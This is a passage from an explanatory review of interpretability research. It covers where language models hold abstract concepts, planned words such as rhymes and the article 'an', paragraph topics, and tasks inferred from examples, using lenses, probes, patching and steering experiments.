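Of these, persistence is the most informative about abstract content. A word that stays at the top while the model reads several different tokens can't just be a copy of the current token or a guess at the next one. The number of J-lens vectors active at once also rises, from near zero in the first third to about 25 in the band, but this count overstates the number of separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present anywhere in the band at a time, and only one or two at a single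 layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them were present after it had read only a few. The lens was apparently picking up the category "animal" through the words that belong to it.

The borders are approximate. The researchers sampled layers about four percentage points of depth apart, which they note makes the transitions look sharper than they are. In some models, the change is more gradual or the blocks contain smaller blocks. The researchers chose the upper border after looking at the data, without a principled definition of what separates workspace content from output. The next token sometimes appears well before 92% depth.

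The lower border is more doubtful because all of the measures depend on the J-lens. A region that the lens can't read would look the same as one with no content that the model could put into words. An average link to the final layer is least reliable for the early layers, which are furthest from the end of the network. Anthropic's researchers leave open whether the first third of the layers lacks such content.

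A lens can miss content in this way. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) studied Ouro-2.6B, a model that runs its 48 layers four times before it produces a token. A J-lens aimed at the end of the fourth run showed only punctuation in the first three runs. When Wang and Reid fitted a separate lens for the end of each run, meaningful words appeared from the second run on. Ouro's design makes the problem worse than in an ordinary model, but an empty reading far from the lens's target is still weak evidence that a layer holds no content.

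### An ambiguous word settles on one reading

An experiment with mixed inputs gives evidence for the lower border that does not depend on the lens. Anthropic's researchers took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, and replaced the country's input vector with a blend of two countries:

e(α) = (1 − α) e_B + α e_A

With α = 0 the input is purely country B, and with α = 1 it is purely country A. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, varied α in steps, and recorded the state at the blended position after every sampled layer. They then measured how far each state lay along the line from the pure-B state to the pure-A state at the same layer:

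share(α) = (h(α) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / ‖h(1) − h(0)‖²

In early layers, the share rose smoothly with α, so a 60% blend gave a state roughly 60% of the way along. From about 38% depth onward, the share stayed near 0 or 1 and switched abruptly at a threshold value of α. Slightly more of country A in the input could then change the state from representing B to representing A.

Averaging over sentences could hide intermediate states, so the researchers also looked at single trials at the most ambiguous blend. In early layers, the shares clustered around 0.5. By about half depth, most trials had moved close to one country or the other when measured within the J-space, but many were still near the middle when measured outside it. Deeper in the band, the trials had separated on both measures.

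The change builds up over a range of layers. The amount of extra country A needed to move the share from 10% to 90% fell steeply between about 21% and 42% depth. Unmixed country names appeared in the J-lens before 38%, so the lens can detect some content in those earlier layers. A clear reading of an ambiguous input appears only by about 38%.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache had asked for a test of this kind. In their global workspace theory, a stimulus at the threshold of awareness triggers "ignition", a sudden, self-amplifying spread of one interpretation through the brain. Dehaene and colleagues first wrote in their commentary that the J-space had not been shown to have this property. After seeing the new result, they accepted that the J-space quickly moves to an all-or-none representation, but they still consider it unclear whether its limits resemble those of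 the human workspace.

The result bears on layer order whether or not the comparison with the brain holds. It is limited, however, because no real token has a blended input vector. The model might settle on a meaning for an ambiguous word such as "bank" at a different depth, because it could need several layers to gather the context that decides between the word's meanings.

### Intermediate results appear in order

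If the middle layers carry out reasoning, the steps of a calculation should appear there in order. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it answers correctly with 49. The model has to compute 4 + 17 = 21, then 21 × 2 = 42, then 42 + 7 = 49, without writing any of it down.

None of the three numbers appears in the J-lens in roughly the first third of the network. They then rise in the ranking together, which suggests that the lens first picks up something general about numbers or about the range of the answer. They separate at about 71% depth, where 21 reaches the top. The number 42 reaches the top at about 79% depth, and 49 does so only in the final layers.

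To check that the model uses the numbers at these depths, the researchers averaged its internal states over many prompts in which an intermediate had its original value, and over others in which it had a different value. They then added the difference between the two averages to the state at a single layer. Replacing 21 changed the answer only at around 71% depth. Replacing 42 changed it at around 79%, and replacing 49 changed it in the last few layers. These patches do not use J-lens vectors, so the agreement between the two methods is good evidence that the order comes from the model and not from the J-lens.

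An experiment on Sonnet 4.5 shows that the later steps operate on the earlier results. Replacing 42 with 63 in the J-space made the model much more likely to answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 instead favoured 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Both swaps inserted 63, so they would have had the same effect if they had only pushed the model towards saying a certain number.

The order also appears in factual questions. For the prompt about the animal that spins webs, swapping "spider" for "ant" in the J-space changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, these swaps produced the matching answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, swapping the animal took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer. This suggests that the animal swap doesn't work just by swapping some of the "8" already contained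 in the vector for "spider". If it did, both swaps should work at the same depth.

Early and late parts of the band also affect behaviour differently. In 63 test items, a sentence hinted at a concept, for example at France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre. The model was told either to name that country or to name a different one. Removing the J-lens vector for "France" at 75–92% depth made the model less likely to write "France" under both instructions, which is consistent with these layers preparing the word for output. Removing it at 38–54% left the model able to name France but made it about five times as likely to write "France" when told to avoid it. The early part of the band thus seems to hold the concept for use in reasoning, in this case to rule it out.

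### Much of the work bypasses the middle content

Not everything a model computes passes through all three regions in order. In the arithmetic example, swapping 4 or 17 for other numbers in the J-space had almost no effect, so the model apparently does the first addition outside it. Other tasks don't depend on the J-space at all. Anthropic's researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" had appeared in the J-lens in both kinds of task, but the model used it only when it had to report the language or reason from it.

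Removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position also affected some tasks much more than others. When applied over enough layers, it reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero. Scores on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification hardly changed. Performance on maths word problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

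A task can therefore need middle layers without needing the content that the J-lens shows there. Information about Spanish grammar and spelling must reach the output, and the layers between 38% and 92% of the model's depth presumably help carry it there. The workspace band is the range of layers where verbalizable content appears, but those layers also do a much larger amount of other processing.

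### Does the order hold in other models?

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model with 64 layers. They built their J-lens from 25 prompts, which should be enough, since Anthropic found that 10 worked almost as well as 1,000. Their comparison of layers again showed blocks, but less distinct ones. Nanda counts four or five overlapping bands, two or three of which correspond to the workspace.

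Other results were mixed. The team replicated the tests in which the model works out a foreign-language answer through an English intermediate, both by reading the intermediate and by swapping it. They also replicated the test with misspelled words, but not the poetry or arithmetic tests. Nanda considers experimental error or the weaker model plausible reasons for those failures. In the two-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate worked, but swapping the answer always worked better. This leaves open an objection that the Sonnet experiment ruled out, which is that "France" and "Paris" might both reflect a general idea of Frenchness from the start, and Qwen might get from one to the other by adding something like a "capital city" direction. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy to require separate steps.

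The team also noticed Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does it mean" in the J-lens after lines whose genre was unclear, such as a line of verse that reads like prose until it breaks off. Shortly afterwards, "song" or "poem" appeared. Steering against these tokens made the model worse at recognising puns and continuing rhymes. The finding is preliminary, and the example prompts were selected by hand, but it suggests that middle layers may represent the need to interpret a text before they represent the interpretation. An English vocabulary might have no single token for this need, in which case the J-lens would not show it.

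The J-lens did badly in an informal test on the older GPT-2, which checked how highly the lens ranked the model's own next token at each layer. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, and fitting the J-lens on more text didn't change the outcome for the small model. This is limited evidence against the J-lens, because predicting the next token is also what it does worst in Sonnet 4.5, and the test did not look for unspoken intermediates, which are the reason to use the lens. But the J-lens also did worse when the target was a token up to five places ahead, although its formula includes effects on later positions. Small models may have little verbalizable content in their middle layers, or the averaged matrix may be a poor approximation for them. In either case, the band from 38% to 92% can't be assumed to exist in GPT-2.

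Looped models give a more direct test of what creates the order, because they run the same layers more than once. Wang and Reid compared two looped models, Ouro and Huginn-0125, with Qwen3.6-27B, counting each run of a layer as a separate step. Ouro runs its 48 layers four times, so it has 192 steps. Huginn-0125 has 68 steps, because it runs two opening layers once, four core layers 16 times, and two closing layers once.

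Ouro has four workspace bands, one in each run, and its training may explain why. The developers trained the model to produce a usable prediction at the end of every run, so each run has to finish in a form close to output, and the next has to build up abstract content again. Wang and Reid followed the concept "Italy" through the prompt "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". The J-lens matrices carried "Italy" from a run's band to the end of that run, but not from the second run's band to the third's, although the model represented "Italy" in both. Only about a tenth of the expected signal for "Italy" reached the third band, while the state as a whole kept 27–46% of its size. Each run tends to restore the original content, so changing Ouro's answer requires an intervention in every remaining run.

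Huginn's developers trained only its final prediction, and it shows no such cycle. The amount of J-space content stays flat through all 16 repetitions, then changes in a single step when the closing layers begin. The same four layers run at the start and end of this plateau, so their position in the stack can't determine what kind of content they process. The content still remains distinct from the output until the closing layers run.

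Results from the two looped models suggest that the last stage of the order follows from training. A model moves towards output wherever training requires a readable prediction, which in an ordinary model is only at the end. The first stage is also unsurprising, because a model can't represent the topic of a sentence until attention has combined information from its words. The substantive claim is that a long stretch of middle layers holds concepts that are neither in the input nor about to be written, and that the model reasons with them. For the Claude models, interventions as well as readings support this claim, as do some measurements that don't use the J-lens. For Qwen, the evidence supports a middle region with abstract content but not a single well-defined band. There is too little evidence from small models to say much about them.

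The percentages come from Sonnet 4.5. A search for a particular state in another model can reasonably start in the middle layers, but it still needs to cover the whole network, because the band spans more than half of Sonnet's depth and a single concept can peak at more than one depth, as Henry found. Even within the band, the depth at which a number appears depends on its step in the calculation, so the same concept may well appear at different depths in different prompts.

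## Where are planned words held before they are written?

A model's vectors often carry information about a word before the model writes it. Koyena Pal and colleagues showed this in *Future Lens* (2023) by decoding upcoming tokens from single internal vectors. They did not call this planning, but later work did. Dong and colleagues (2025) asked models to write stories, trained probes to predict features of the stories from the vectors for the request, and took a successful probe as evidence of a plan. Hanna and Ameisen think this evidence is insufficient, because it does not show that the supposed plan causes the later word (forward planning) or shapes the words before it (backward planning).

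Future words could also be readable from a model's internal state as a by-product of ordinary next-word prediction. Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine (2024) contrast two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something now because it will be useful at a later position. In breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps predict the next word, and the same information happens to be useful later. For example, after processing "The hikers reached the", a model may represent mountain scenery because that helps it predict "summit". A probe could use the same state to predict that "view" will appear a few words later, although the model has computed nothing specifically for "view".

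A probe would succeed in either case, so Hanna and Ameisen repeated this kind of experiment and added a patch. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduces a new animal. A probe used the vectors at the last token of the request to predict which of four common animals the model would name. For Llama-3-8B, the probe's F1 score (an accuracy measure averaged over the four animals, where 1 is perfect) was 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer except the first. They then patched the model by replacing those vectors with the ones from a request that had produced a different animal. The model switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases and usually still named the original animal.

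The patch covered all layers at once, so it can't have failed because of a wrong choice of layer. The model might combine information from several positions, or it might not choose an animal until it has to write one. The stories suggest the second explanation. In one of them, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage, and "small, curious" could describe almost any animal.

### Rhymes at the line break

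Rhyme is a better test because it constrains the end of the line in advance. Before probing couplets, Ma and Rui measured how many tokens ahead probes could predict in ordinary text. They took 1,200 passages from The Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and other documents, and trained probes to predict the token that the model would write one or more places ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies at any layer of the three models.

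In the couplets, the rhyme word comes about eight tokens after the line break on average, but probes at the line break predicted it far better than that distance would suggest. They also did better than probes at the first words of the second line, which are closer to the rhyme. The information is therefore concentrated at the end of the first line and doesn't simply build up as the rhyme approaches.

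This concentration grows with model size. At each layer, Ma and Rui compared the accuracy of a probe at the line break with that of a probe at the first word after it, then took the largest gap across layers. In Gemma-3, this gap rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, it was indistinguishable from zero up to 8 billion parameters and clearly positive in the largest models.

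Patching gave very different results. Ma and Rui replaced the vectors at one position in every layer at once, and the table shows how often the second line then used the source prompt's rhyme.

| Model | Patch at the last word of line 1 | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B had a planning site at the line break. In the other 13, patching at the line break changed the rhyme in at most 7% of completions. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe can read the rhyme at the line break, but both models take it from the last word of the first line.

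### The handoff in Gemma-3-27B

In the early layers of Gemma-3-27B, replacing the vector at the last word in a single layer redirects the rhyme. Around layer 30 of 62 (48% depth), this effect drops sharply and the effect of patching the line break rises. The line-break effect peaks at layer 33 (53% depth), where 63% of completions take the new rhyme. Ma and Rui call this shift from the last word to the line break a handoff. It does not occur in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, where patching the last word works throughout the model.

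In the upper layers, replacing the vector at "fright", the line's last word, no longer changes the ending, so later positions do not get the rhyme from that word there. By that depth, the model depends on the copy at the line break. This partly answers Ma and Rui's worry that the line break might influence the rhyme only when a researcher inserts something there.

The result comes from five pairs of prompts. The rate at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs, and the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 48% to 78%. But two checks support the result. When Ma and Rui inserted vectors of zeros, or vectors from an unrelated sentence about the weather, at the last word, the model produced almost none of the new rhymes. Steering, which they tested on many more lines, also showed a handoff near layer 30. Between layers 30 and 40 (48–65% depth), steering at the line break produced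 the intended rhyme in 85–95% of completions.

Ma and Rui then looked for the parts of the model that move the rhyme. Each layer's attention consists of several heads, which work in parallel and can draw on different earlier positions. Replacing the output of any one head at the line break had no measurable effect. They therefore ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly each head attends from the line break to the last word, and replaced the highest-ranked ones together. Replacing up to three heads had almost no effect, but replacing five produced the new rhyme in 46% of completions.

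A stricter test isolates the route from the last word to the line break. Ma and Rui changed only the vector at the last word, recorded the five heads' resulting outputs at the line break, and inserted only those outputs into an otherwise unchanged run. The new rhyme appeared in 57% of completions, about 90% of what replacing the whole vector achieves. Randomly chosen heads, heads that attend to the comma, and the MLPs had no effect. The five heads are in layers 28 and 30, at 45% and 48% depth, just below the layers where the rhyme starts to depend on the line break instead of the last word. The 90% figure is uncertain because there were so few prompts.

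Other models may have a planning site at the line break. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) steered 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Like Ma and Rui, they steered at a single token by adding the average difference between two rhyme sounds, for example to move a line from the sound of "sick" to that of "pain". Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in nearly all models, and the steered lines rhymed about as reliably as unsteered ones. Steering at the line break worked only in some models, including Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui did not test any Gemma 2 model.

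A change in the last word of the second line is only weak evidence that the model planned it. Steering the vector for "sick" towards "pain" in an early layer is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt. Any model that can rhyme should then rhyme with "pain", even if it retrieves the rhyme only at the end of the second line.

### "An" before "accountant"

In the clearest case of backward planning, the planned word comes immediately after the word it affects. Hanna and Ameisen built 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", of which 353 should be followed by "a" and 105 by "an". They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

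All the models chose "a" correctly more than 80% of the time. Only the largest did as well on "an", and the two smallest always wrote "a". The small models fail even though they can work out the answer. In a similar task with counting, they wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog", which has the right number but the wrong verb.

To look for a plan, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that researchers train to reproduce the output of one MLP from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time:

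z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

MLP output ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the vector that enters the MLP, f is a simple non-linear function, and z lists the activations of 163,840 features. Because most entries of z are zero, each active feature tends to correspond to one concept. Researchers identify the concept from the texts that activate the feature most and the words whose scores it raises. Hanna and Ameisen called a feature a planning feature if it was active at "is" and either raised the score of the planned noun or had that noun in at least five of its ten most activating texts.

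In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" are active at "is" and activate other features that raise the score of "an". When Hanna and Ameisen set the planning features to zero, the probability of the correct article fell almost only where that article was "an". When they multiplied the planning features by five in cases that a model had got wrong, the probability of "an" rose sharply. This also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often choose the wrong article without this intervention. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help.

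The difference between "a" and "an" makes sense if "a" is the default. A model can write "a" most of the time without having selected a noun, but it needs to select the noun before writing "an".

The features for "accountant" raise "an" mainly through intermediate features. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features while freezing all the others, most of the effect disappeared. It therefore doesn't come mainly from the direction for "accountant" resembling the one for "an" in the unembedding. Similar results held for sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to choose "is" because the next word is "1". The model is much less likely to have stored that combination as a single phrase, as it might have done with "an accountant".

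Some agreement tasks gave less clear results. Spanish nouns take "el" or "la" depending on their gender, but the models had few planning features for these nouns, and the interventions had little effect. In ten Chinese prompts, the model had to choose a measure word, which depends on the noun much as "loaf" goes with "bread". Replacing the planning features with those from another prompt changed the measure word to the expected one in up to 52% of cases.

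These experiments place the plan at the word "is", but they don't give it a depth, because the search accepted features from any layer.

### Rhymes that shape the line

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) first reported backward planning over a whole line, in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Maar and colleagues recount that features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. This removed "like a starving" as well as "rabbit", so suppression also changed words that come before the planned one. When they inserted a word that did not rhyme, such as "green", the model ended the line with it.

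This is strong evidence for the examples it covers. But there are few of them, and outside researchers can't repeat the experiment because the model is closed.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a second result, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given "The soldier marched into the night," the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When Anthropic's researchers swapped the J-lens vector for "fight" with the one for "light", the ending became "morning light". The swap changed both the rhyme word and the adjective leading up to it, which meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. Because the researchers made the swap at every token position, the experiment shows that the model uses the planned word but not that it reads the copy at the start of the line. Nanda's team tried the poetry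 test on Qwen 3.6 27B and did not reproduce the result.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller open model. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for features that point towards a later word under the logit lens. They counted such a feature as a plan only if subtracting it at an earlier position changed the next word, changed at least one of the words in between, and removed the later word from the line. No feature passed this test. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, where the model combined cues about sound with cues about compulsion from the phrase "had to grab". They call this improvisation, meaning that the model produces a good rhyme without having chosen it in advance.

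Qwen3 models also work out the rhyme late in the line. Hanna and Ameisen traced how these models complete couplets and found features that become active near the end of the second line. These features direct attention to the end of the first line, which brings over information about its sound, such as "rhymes with -ayed". When the researchers boosted these features early in the line, most of the models rhymed more than two tokens sooner than usual. When they suppressed the features, fewer than 20% of lines rhymed in all but the smallest model, even though the models had rhymed all of these couplets correctly before.

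Replacing the sound features at the end of the first line with those from another couplet still changed the rhyme in about 40% of cases in the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. This fits Hanna and Ameisen's definition of forward planning. The words between that point and the rhyme also changed, and in the larger models they changed more than random sampling would explain.

But steering can change a line without making it lead up to the new rhyme. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the steered and original lines, then steered the model towards the new rhyme as it finished each one. If the steered line had led up to that rhyme, the model should have produced the rhyme more often after it than after the original. It produced the rhyme about equally often after both, so the evidence for backward planning is weak.

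Maar and colleagues reach a more positive conclusion with a different test. They took second lines that a model had written, removed the first line and the final word, and had the same model complete the line again. If the original line was "And stood for years, enduring every trick" and the model often returns to a word in "-ick" without having seen the first line, the remaining words of the second line favour that rhyme. All of the models returned to the original rhyme more often than chance. However, a shared topic might produce the same result. A first line about the night makes words about darkness likely in the second, and these make "night" a likely ending, whether or not the model planned it.

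Steering changes the intended rhyme while keeping the first line the same, which controls for the topic. In one example from Gemma2 9B, "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", where the earlier words clearly lead up to "light". Maar and colleagues found that steering shifted the intermediate words across their models, and concluded that models as small as 1 billion parameters plan.

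Both papers can be right if models prepare for the rhyme only slightly, or only in some lines. A small tendency for lines to suit their rhyme is enough to beat chance in Maar and colleagues' test, but Hanna and Ameisen require the steered line to suit the new rhyme better than an unrelated line does.

Hanna and Ameisen found some support for the second possibility. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word, such as "night", became active shortly before a phrase such as "in the night". They boosted such features while the models continued unrelated children's stories. In one story, a girl who originally saw a cat and started to follow it instead "saw a cat in the night". In the largest model, about 10% of the outputs made sense and contained the word, with the preceding words adapted to fit it. These features appear to represent plans for a phrase rather than a whole line.

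### Paragraphs, programs and paths

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, looked for plans that cover a whole paragraph rather than a single word. They tried to reconstruct the next paragraph from the vectors at the blank line before it, mainly in Llama-3.2-3B, using two methods. The first copies the vectors into an otherwise empty prompt and lets the model continue writing. The second trains a linear map from the vectors to a numerical summary of the coming paragraph, which a separate model then turns into text.

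They compared the reconstructions with the real paragraph by cosine similarity between text embeddings. Text written from an empty prompt scored 0.20, and text written with the full context scored 0.82. Copying the vectors scored 0.43, and using the linear map scored 0.55. Showing the model the first five tokens of the real paragraph scored 0.50, so the vectors at the blank line help about as much as those five tokens.

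Most of this information concerns the topic. A language model judged 76% of reconstructions from the linear map to be at least in a related field, but only 3% to share details with some supporting facts. With copied vectors, 15% shared such details. A similar attempt to recover the outline of a whole document from the start of the answer yielded little beyond the document's general subject.

Pochinkov and colleagues also tested which layers decide the topic of an upcoming paragraph. In two runs, they asked a model to write a paragraph about cleaning a house and then a second one, about a kidney disease in one run and monster trucks in the other. They took the vectors at the blank line between the paragraphs and combined the lower layers from one run with the upper layers from the other, varying the layer where they switched. In this 42-layer model, the first 25 layers had little effect on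 the topic and layers 25 to 35 had the most, which they summarise as 60–80% depth. The last layer had a separate effect, probably because it determines the first word of the paragraph.

The information also appears late in the text. In Gemma-2-9B, reconstructions from just before the blank line had an average similarity of 0.12 to the second topic, across 20 pairs of topics. The similarity rose to 0.48 at the blank line and 0.65 just after it.

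Pochinkov and colleagues define planning as decodable information about the next paragraph, so these results count as planning by their definition. The results don't meet Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning. In the depth experiment, the request had already named both topics, so the model only had to retrieve the second one at the right moment. Copying the vectors into an empty prompt shows that they are enough to produce text on the topic, but not that the model relies on them in the original run, where it can still attend to the request.

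Code has longer dependencies, and its problems have a clear right answer. Nainani and colleagues applied their test to 60 short Python problems that Gemma-2-2B could solve. In one, the model had to form the largest number from a list of digits. A feature for "sort" was active at layer 17 of 26 (65% depth) just before the first line of code. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model began its program differently, never sorted the digits and got the wrong answer. On other problems, and sometimes at neighbouring tokens in the same program, the model improvised.

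Another of their cases is less convincing as a plan. In a problem about tetrahedral numbers, they traced the plan for a "2" in the final formula to a feature in the first layer, at the word "find", about 160 tokens earlier. A vector in that layer contains little beyond the word itself and some information about what came before it, so suppressing the feature may have changed how the model read the question.

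Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoid choosing a target word. They measure how much a model's state before it starts writing has in common with its state at each later token. A second network compresses each set of vectors into one of a small number of codes. The researchers then calculate the mutual information between the codes A and B:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

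The sum runs over all pairs of codes. It is zero if knowing one code doesn't help predict the other, and it grows as one code predicts the other better.

Small models, about the size of the smallest GPT-3, were trained on artificial tasks. In one task, the model continued sequences from an invented grammar. The mutual information fell quickly with distance, to about a fifth of its initial value ten tokens after the first generated one. In the other task, the model read a shuffled list of connections between numbered points and had to write a path from point 1 to point 2. The mutual information stayed high along the path. For paths with two intermediate points, the initial state shared more information with the second point than with the first, as if the model had worked backwards from the goal.

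The initial state also contained information about the correct path that the model did not take. Each map had two correct paths and at least one false trail. The initial state shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct path as with a false trail on the shorter paths, and 1.45 times as much on the longer ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku likewise had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break.

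Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also trained probes on the grammar task to predict later tokens from the initial state. The probes clearly beat guessing only for the next token, and beyond that their scores hardly varied with distance. This does not show that the model lacked information about later tokens, since the probes had to learn from an enormous number of inputs.

Mutual information is limited evidence of planning because it measures only statistical association. The list of connections already determines which paths are correct, so a state that merely recorded the list well could have high mutual information with later steps. No one tested whether changing the state would change the path.

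### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as "planning". Results for Qwen3 vary with the test used, but they don't contradict each other. At 32 billion parameters, a probe can read the rhyme at the line break, which counts as planning if decodability is enough. Replacing the vectors at the line break has no effect, so the model has no planning site there. Steering at the last word changes the rhyme in Qwen3 models, which counts as forward planning. However, models with up to 14 billion parameters hardly adjust the rest of the line to lead up to the new rhyme, so by Hanna and Ameisen's standard they do little backward planning in couplets.

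Position accounts for another part. A model without a planning site at the line break can still read the rhyme sound from the first line's last word at any later position. This counts as planning if the model reads the sound early and uses it to choose the words that lead up to the rhyme. The Qwen3 circuits mostly read it only just before the second line's last word, which is looking up the first line rather than planning.

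Size helps within a model family but doesn't explain the differences between families. Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B but has no handoff. Gemma's separate tokens for the comma and the line break can't explain Gemma-3-27B's handoff either, because Gemma-3-12B splits the text the same way and its line break has no effect. Ma and Rui don't settle whether the cause is the architecture or the training.

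The task also matters. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan separately for each kind of problem, and only where planning improves their predictions enough. Choosing between "a" and "an" comes up constantly in ordinary text, while couplets are rare. They also note that in standard training a model always continues from the correct text. If it wrongly predicts "a", it still continues from "an", so it never has to finish a sentence it began badly. In reinforcement learning on its own outputs, a model does have to continue from its mistakes, which might encourage more planning, though none of these studies tests that.

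Few of the experiments give the depth at which a plan is held. Information about the rhyme moves to the line break about 48% of the way through the layers of Gemma-3-27B, the topic of the next paragraph has the most effect at 60–80%, and the feature for "sort" in Gemma-2-2B is at 65%. These depths all lie within the workspace band of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the band is so wide that this is at most weak evidence of a common location. The token position can matter more than the layer when looking for a plan. In Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break does not detectably change the rhyme at any of the 80 layers, while patching one word earlier changes it at most layers.

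## Where are the task and the goal held?

A task or a goal can shape everything a model writes, whereas a planned word shapes a phrase or a line. Researchers use the word "goal" for at least three things. A prompt can imply a task, as when a few examples show that the model should answer with colours. A user can give the model an instruction to remember while writing about something else. And an agent, meaning a model that takes a series of actions, can work towards an end state, such as reaching a certain square in a maze. Causal experiments, which change a model's internal states, show fairly clearly where models hold implied tasks. The evidence on held instructions and end states comes mostly from reading internal states without changing them.

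### A task inferred from examples

Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a language model answers "Yellow". The prompt never names the task, so the model has to infer it from the examples. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, asked whether the model condenses the examples into a single vector. If T is the whole model, S the set of examples and x the query ("Corn"), their proposal is

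T([S, x]) = f(x; θ), where θ = A(S)

The layers up to some layer L, called A, turn the examples into a task vector θ. The remaining layers, called f, apply θ to the query.

To obtain θ without influence from the query, they put a dummy query, "Plum", after the examples and saved the vector at the final arrow after layer L. They then ran the model on "Corn →" with no examples and replaced the arrow's vector at layer L with the saved one. If the saved vector held only the answer to the dummy query, the model should output "Purple". If it outputs "Yellow", the vector carried the task.

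The experiments covered 18 tasks, including translation, antonyms and capital cities, on seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The patched models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples, while unpatched models without examples reached only 10–20%. Patching worked badly on some tasks. For example, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, converted letters to lowercase correctly 100% of the time with examples but only 46% of the time with the patch.

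The patch worked best at a similar middle layer in LLaMA models with 32, 40 and 60 layers. Accuracy should fall at later layers even if they still hold the task, because a late patch overwrites whatever the model has already computed about "Corn" at the arrow and may insert the finished answer for "Plum".

To test whether such a vector still determines the output when the prompt contains conflicting examples, Hendel and colleagues gave LLaMA models examples of one task and inserted the vector for another. With examples that turned verbs into the past tense and a vector for the "-ing" form, the model wrote the "-ing" form 95% of the time. With examples that asked for the last item of a list and a vector for the first item, it gave the first item 78% of the time. The later layers thus rely mainly on the vector, although they can still attend to the examples.

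Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of the model that carry the task to the last token. They averaged each attention head's output over many prompts for a task. They then ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, which demonstrate no task, and inserted one head's average at a time:

effect of a head = P(correct answer, with the head's output set to its average) − P(correct answer)

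They averaged this effect over tasks and prompts and selected the heads with the largest averages, 10 out of 448 in GPT-J. These heads are mostly in the early-middle layers and attend mainly to the answers in the examples. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs for that task.

Adding this vector at the last token, about a third of the way through the model, makes the model perform the task without examples. At layer 9 of 28 (32% depth), it raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. At layer 26 of 80 (33% depth), it raised Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only queries that the models answer correctly when given ten examples. The vector also works in ordinary sentences. GPT-J rarely completed 'The word "x", means' with the opposite of x, but with the antonym vector it did so 55% of the time.

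The effect of adding a function vector drops sharply in late layers. Todd and colleagues add the vector to the existing hidden state, so lost information about the query can't explain the drop, as it might for a task vector. They conclude that a function vector triggers further computation in later layers instead of supplying the answer. Inserting it at 33% depth works because enough layers remain to carry out the task. But the vector combines the outputs of heads from several layers, so when the model processes real examples, it may not have computed the whole vector by that depth.

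Different sets of heads can also produce equally good vectors. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects heads by how far their output on a task differs from their average output on general text. For one task, its ten heads and the ten chosen by Todd and colleagues' method had two in common, yet the better vector from each set scored 0.40. Many heads apparently carry overlapping information about the task.

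### When the task becomes usable

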